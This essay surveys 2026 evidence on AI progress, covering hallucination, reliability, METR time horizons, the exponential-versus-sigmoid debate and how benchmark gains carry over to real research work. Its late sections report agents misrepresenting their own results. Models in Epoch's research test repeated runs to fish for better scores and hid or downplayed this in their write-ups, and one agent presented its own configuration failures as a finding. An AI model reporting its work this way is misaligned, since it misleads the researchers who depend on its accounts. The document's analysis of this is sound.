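If a model misjudges 10% of the mixture of true and false answers, at least about 20% of what it generates will be false. The corrections to this estimate are small when there are many more false answers than true ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, as they usually do after pretraining.

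The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many never appear. A birdwatcher who has seen many species just once can expect to see more new ones. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of scoring discourages this. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One says it doesn't know the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six right and scores 76, although it has made 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Training on human ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of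 LLMs at Scale* points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they should be before answering a benchmark question, and deducting points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so on average an answer with a 50% chance of being right loses 4 points, and one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

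"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything, but it would be useless for most purposes. The important measure for a useful model is how many questions it must decline to avoid false answers.

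How often the models of 2026 hallucinate depends on how obscure the questions are and whether the model can look things up, so no single figure describes it. *Humanity's First Exam* does show how often models express doubt when they are wrong about something easy. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge read one failed response for each question that a model had answered wrongly. OpenAI's models had expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of these cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. A second AI judge found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. Most of the mistakes were misread pictures, so these figures are weak evidence about invented facts. But people using OpenAI's or Google's models would usually have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

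Kalai and colleagues also count false statements about the question itself as hallucinations, and one of these has a known fix. They asked V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten separate trials it answered either two or three. Language models receive text in chunks instead of single letters, which makes counting letters awkward. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one, but no such procedure would have produced Kalai's birthday.

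### Reliability

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that language models would inevitably drift away from correct answers, because each word they produce carries some chance of error and these chances compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw the same weakness in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, and that they couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

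LeCun assumes that a model never fixes its mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, with 17 million lines. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody fixed, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about 1 in 24 million. The proof holds because Lean rejects faulty steps, so Claude and Alpöge could revise it until everything passed.

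Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal when nothing catches the mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try at *Humanity's First Exam*. The gap was 29.4 points when Kelly and colleagues counted only sets in which all sixteen answers were right. Some of Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer harmless questions, but counting these as correct would raise its score by only 4.4 points.

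The newer models that improved so much on pictures are also more consistent across the whole exam. GPT-6.2 Astra had about half as many imperfect sets as GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 about half as many as Fable 5.1.

The remaining failures are oddly narrow. Among the top 12 models, in most sets where a model failed at all, it failed only one of the four versions of the question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked the ability altogether should tend to fail all four. Different models also tend to fail the same version. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three versions had 11 failures in 324 tries combined.

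A developer could therefore test a model on several closely related questions, see it answer them all correctly, and still miss the one it gets wrong. Asking a second model to check the first is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both may fail on the same question.

### Judgement

Some work has no answer that a program can check, such as choosing a research question or judging whether an argument is good. In early 2025, Marcus doubted that reinforcement learning would work well on such open-ended problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

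METR published a larger set of results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs.

News reports of the result don't fully agree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Yet both quote METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

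METR's phrase is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model cleared the bar, but it is consistent with the claim that no design was useful if a design can clear the bar without being ready for use. On that reading, models went from clear failure to a borderline pass within a year but had not yet produced an evaluation that METR would want.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which it lists in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts. People rated each critique for qualities such as clarity, correctness, and how successfully it attacks its target. The idea is that people who can't agree on whether an ethical theory is true may still agree on whether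 an objection to it is good.

One position text is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters scored the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are too.

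Cooper and colleagues found that models that are stronger in general scored better on the dataset, but that reasoning before answering usually didn't help, although it does in mathematics. Their test is a shaky measure of judgement, though. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model gets much of its score by agreeing with one person. A model could also score well by guessing the ratings from the style of the writing, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always rated strong, while critiques written by models are more often rated weak.

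METR also has few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The evidence suggests that models are currently weak in judgement, but there is too little of it to show how fast they are improving.

### Does automatic checking explain the difference?

Language models have improved enormously at mathematics while their judgement seems to lag, which fits the view that flaws disappear where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks.

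But language models have also done well at tasks that no program can check, such as sensibly continuing Marcus's story about cranberry juice. GPT-3 had improved a great deal on his questions by 2022, before developers trained reasoning models on checkable problems. Peer review is another such task. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors, who did not know which was which, preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases, as did an AI judge. Editors may reward thoroughness more than insight, but peer review calls for judgement, and the AI did well at it.

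Other flaws have persisted in tasks whose answers are easy to check. A count of the mugs in a picture is as easy to check as a sum, but miscounting objects was among the most common errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Epoch AI found that progress had not accelerated on WeirdML V2, an automatically scored test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test, though it had too little early data to be sure.

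Automatic checking can make hallucination worse. If a program marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" counts as wrong, so a model trained to score well learns to guess instead.

A better explanation is that a flaw goes away most completely when the model can find its own mistakes while it works, either by reasoning or with a tool. A model can spell out DEEPSEEK, reread a riddle or check a proof in Lean, because everything it needs is in the question or available to it. Thinking harder won't supply a birthday it never learned or reveal a mug it failed to see. Better training can still make those errors rarer, as it did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

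This explanation comes from the cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on others. Hu and colleagues' work on judging pictures offers a small test. Their model agreed with people much more often after their system marked the relevant objects.

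## Whether progress is exponential or flattening

Scores on ordinary benchmarks flatten as they near 100%, even if the models go on improving, so they can't show whether AI progress is slowing. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete, have no such maximum, so people on both sides use them to argue about the shape of progress. Something grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same amount of time. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and then flattens towards an upper limit. Its inflection point is where growth starts to slow.

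### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people with suitable expertise on a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, uses 228 tasks that take from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

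Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success to the time people need, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling choices. The curve is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. METR estimates h and b from the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and b is 1. The model then passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, and 20% of four-hour tasks. If b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes.

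On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would imply about 60% if the attempts were independent.

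METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. The January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period but 131 days for models released since 2023, a rate of nearly sevenfold growth a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

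Part of the speed-up in the January revision came from changing the set of test tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

### A sigmoid with its bend in the past

METR considered a sigmoid in its original paper but rejected an early plateau because the best-fitting curve had its inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. If they were right, progress had already been slowing for eight months when the paper came out.

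Their curve also has a ceiling. A sigmoid has the form

horizon = C / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

where C is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, d is the release date and m is the date of the inflection point. When d equals m, the exponential term is 1 and the horizon is C/2. The ceiling is therefore always twice the value at the inflection point.

METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on June 6, so the ceiling is twice that, about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. The line only approximates the fitted curve, but that curve typically missed METR's figures by about five minutes.

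OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper came out (Foundation for American Innovation, *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, 2026). METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), so even its lower bound is above the ceiling.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new tasks and Ge and colleagues used results from the old ones. But if the new tasks raised its horizon by as much as they raised GPT-5's, its horizon on the old tasks would still have been nearly eight hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which is missing from the list of 15 models. That is well above the ceiling, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too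 wide for the estimate to prove much by itself.

### Why the curve bent

The bend depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. METR estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at twice METR's estimate would add 29 (5.4 squared) to the total error, while one that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by 10% would add 299 (17.3 squared).

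Whether the curve looked exponential or sigmoid therefore depended on the last few models. Between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 94 minutes to about 173 in seven months, roughly in a straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. An exponential that doubled every 196 days would have reached about 203 minutes in the same period. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so both curves fit the measurement.

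Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since METR's line was never meant to minimise that kind of error. They tested their curve only on the data they had fitted it to. They consider both exponential growth and a plateau plausible, and do not present the plateau as a firm forecast.

### Progress as a product of techniques

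The paper's second model uses two sigmoids instead of one. One describes the quality of the base model and the other a factor for reasoning, and an AI model's horizon depends on the product of the two. In this account, one technique can keep overall progress going while another levels off.

Suppose, for example, that three techniques each double a model's horizon every year until they level off. At first the horizon grows eightfold a year, since the doublings multiply. As the techniques level off one by one, growth falls to fourfold, then to twofold, and then stops. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, until it plateaus.

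In this simple version growth can only slow down, but METR found that growth was faster after 2023. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up because it multiplies the base model by 1 plus a reasoning term, which has almost no effect at first but a large one as it grows. They estimated that base models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

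On this model, horizons should have stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Both forecasts were too low. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached only about 6.4 hours by early July, but Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February. The plateau hasn't appeared either. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

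Still, one wrong estimate of the ceiling doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Long before its inflection point, a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential, and many different sigmoids share the same early section. For instance, if horizons are doubling every four months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 13 months later leaves the early curve practically unchanged. Nobody can work out the date of the inflection point from data well before it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, likewise concludes that METR's data fit several kinds of growth.

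Ge and colleagues are also right that continued growth may need new techniques. They interpret METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. Todd similarly expects a new driver of progress to replace a fading one, but he and Ge's group disagree about how safe that assumption is. We can't resolve this disagreement with a trend line, because it combines the effects of all past techniques and contains no information about the next one.

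### Flattening predicted too early

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, collects cases of forecasters who predicted a slowdown too early. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but objects that this needn't happen at the moment someone is analysing it. The United Nations kept predicting that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling as before. Energy forecasters expected each year's record additions of solar power to level off, but they kept growing. His leading example is the paper by Ge and colleagues.

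These examples show that people can repeatedly predict a plateau too early, even with years of contrary data. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts had failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. AI Impacts' list of stalled technologies has the opposite bias.

Alexander also describes a real plateau in the airspeed record. Engineers moved through three or four generations of aircraft, including propellers and turbojets, each taking over when the previous one reached its limits. The last generation, ramjets, topped out at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. This closely matches the pattern Ge and colleagues describe.

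A good engineer could have worked out the ramjet's limit in advance. Alexander asks anyone who predicts that AI will level off to do something similar by modelling the causes of progress, such as data centre growth and better algorithms, and explaining where existing models go wrong. If they prefer to treat AI as a black box, he thinks they should start from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

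### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 the leading models were close to the limit of what METR's task set could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task it attempted.

Because there are so few long tasks, the exact figure depends on choices that make little difference to weaker models' figures. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

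Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can even shorten a model's estimated time horizon. Leading models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve shallower. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

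Estimates at 80% success are also less reliable for other reasons. METR (2026) notes that because it describes each model's curve with only two numbers, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. Moss thinks METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true figure.

The human times are rough as well. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by people are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that seem longest are probably overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Even a 60% cut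 would leave Opus 4.6 at nearly five hours, still above the ceiling implied by the February sigmoid.

For the November update, METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. This raises the limit of what it can measure, but few people will spend weeks on a timed task, and estimated times are a weaker basis for a horizon than measured ones.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier

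Errors in the horizons matter less for the question of exponential growth, because that depends on the slope of the line and not its height. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

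The line would be too flat if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this possible bias.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned what a doubling means. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared that difficulty with the time people need. Difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

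This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability directly and rescaled it, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The overall trend holds, though it may be a better measure of ability than of time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again. Flattening could make horizons rise sharply with little real progress, and steepening could make them stall while models kept improving.

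The pseudonymous writer shash42 (2025) argues more broadly, in *How to game the METR plot*, that the fitted curve produces the straight line almost automatically. In this view, a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on trend, and METR tends to test models it already expects to do better. But a model with the same results as its predecessor would get the same horizon, so the curve can't produce growth unless results improve. The objection is strongest at the top of the range, where one or two extra tasks can move the estimate by hours.

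### Exponential on which scale?

The same improvement in a model can look exponential, steady or flattening, depending on the measure. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, as a model's horizon doubles from 4 hours to 8, then 16, then 32, its chance of passing a task that takes people four hours rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. The percentage flattens even though the horizon grows exponentially. In log-odds, the measure that Todd prefers for benchmark scores, each doubling adds 0.69, so exponential growth in the horizon appears as a straight line.

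Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts both the claim that AI is improving exponentially and the claim that it is hitting a wall. Both claims need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature, and nobody has one for AI capability. The trend in time horizons can still help people estimate when models will reach a horizon that matters for some purpose, such as completing a week's work.

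Lewis's doubt applies equally to evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about the company's training runs and unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR also saw no strong diminishing returns.

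If that is right, the bend has not yet appeared at Anthropic. But outsiders can't check much of the argument, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

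METR's time horizons also describe a limited kind of work. On its software tasks, the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the two were only weakly related when METR tried the same method on understanding videos. Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even in software and research, horizons inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

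## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

The person who writes a benchmark task usually states the goal, supplies every file the model needs, and provides a program or answer key that scores the result. Managers seldom do all of this. Suppose a manager asks an analyst why last month's sales figures look odd. The analyst has to work out which figures the manager means, remember that the firm changed its accounting software in the spring, find out whether a colleague is already fixing the problem, and decide when the explanation is good enough. A model could do all the calculations correctly and still fail at these other steps.

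Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut work because their makers need results they can score mechanically. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. But jobs are easier than benchmarks in one respect, because a colleague can answer a model's questions or correct it partway through, while a model that goes wrong on a benchmark normally gets no help.

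Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. That still counts as failing, because somebody has to find and fix the rest. For instance, when Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

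The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. A model may therefore improve at a task for a long time without saving much labour, and then save a lot once its output no longer needs repair.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Some of the best data on everyday work come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand many of their tasks to agents. In October 2026, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The figure was 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

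How well AI agents do depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models.

For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was wise, so this method probably leaves out many of the vaguer tasks, on which agents tend to do worse. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the 46% may be somewhat too high for the work as a whole.

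The September report also shows that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November rates leave out such successes, so they understate what agents and people can do together.

The doubling in seven months is real progress by this measure, but some of it may come from a change in the tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers at first hand over only coding, and later make monitoring two fifths of the total, the average rises from 25% to about 47% although the agents haven't improved. The tasks did shift somewhat this way, since OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses of agents that grew most between January and August. But it also found that success rates generally rose between January and July within several groups of tasks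 of similar length, so better agents probably explain part of the gain.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a task takes a person three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it, handing it over saves about 83 minutes on average, before counting the time spent explaining the task and checking the result. A researcher comes out ahead if explaining and checking take 30 minutes, but loses time if they take 90. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worthwhile, because in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices.

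### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam compares these internal results with what benchmarks would suggest. He converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines scores from many benchmarks, into a METR-style time horizon, then compares that with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the companies. For matching models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He takes Google's internal figure from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

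The internal horizons behind these ratios are very short. For the best models of September 1, 2026, Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A 33-fold gap means that benchmarks suggest OpenAI's agents can reliably do tasks of about six and a half hours, when in practice they can only do 12-minute tasks reliably. The gap is even larger for *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, which implied horizons more than 110 times those at either company.

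Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks might be impossible.

Random error in the ECI is too small to explain the gap. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while METR's horizons have grown almost sevenfold a year. Five points on the index therefore correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a 33-fold error in the horizon would require an error of about 25 points in the index. Epoch AI's margins of error are usually a few points.

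The conversion from the index to hours is much weaker, because METR has so few long tasks to base it on. Todd puts the 80% horizon of the best models of September 2026 at about three hours, far below 26.7 hours. Three hours is still 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, the benchmark figure falls to about 18 minutes and most of the gap disappears. The gap would then come mainly from how researchers calculate 80% horizons, not from benchmark skills failing to carry over.

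Ratios between short horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, a slightly better agent could have a 30-minute horizon instead of a 12-minute one, which would cut the 33-fold gap to 13-fold.

A lead for Anthropic would matter for Naam's broader conclusion that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than forecasters expect, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than their benchmark scores suggest. The evidence for such a lead is mixed. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but the estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad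 prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. METR found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, though this may not carry over to less clearly defined research. Among public models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score in October.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%, and its 80% horizon no longer measures its ability. The problem has much less effect near 50%. With a tenth of the tasks impossible, a measured success rate of 46% would mean 51% on the possible ones.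 Giving human researchers a sample of the same tasks and seeing how often they fail would settle this.

The choice of 80% also affects how fast OpenAI's agents seem to be improving. Their horizons can be estimated by fitting METR's formula to each month's two success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to about 2.2 hours, which is a doubling about every five months and not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure.

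Each of these curves is based on only two success rates, and the 80% figures are well below the range of tasks OpenAI reported. Still, the curves show how the success rate could double while Naam finds very slow growth in dependable work. Agents were succeeding at more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

### Inventing a training method

OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks they hand to agents, whereas Epoch AI tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the final result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models had to invent a way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5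 had never seen the paper on this method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access.

Neither method came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. After the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules, 15% remained. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

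The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them at all in its own. A research team that used these agents would have to check every result, which would take away much of the benefit.

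The models had difficulty with more than coming up with an idea. Newer models did better but still could not match the human paper, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

The test is demanding because people publish the methods that worked and seldom the many that failed. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched the paper either. Epoch AI also used only one human invention for the comparison. But a similar experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect supports the same conclusion, as none of its agents produced a fundamentally new method.

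Agents may contribute more when they work with people. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement and said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights into pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From code to finished software

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a real project, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or is hard to maintain. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a change into the code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In version 1.1, an agent receives a real open-source project and a description of one problem. The benchmark checks the agent's solution with hidden tests and a maintainer's list of requirements, which covers matters such as style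 and damage to other features. In its *FrontierCode 1.1* review, Epoch AI found too little information to judge how sound the benchmark is.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026, again grading code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This kind of test is closer to real programming than one that checks only whether code works, but someone still chooses the problem and describes it in advance.

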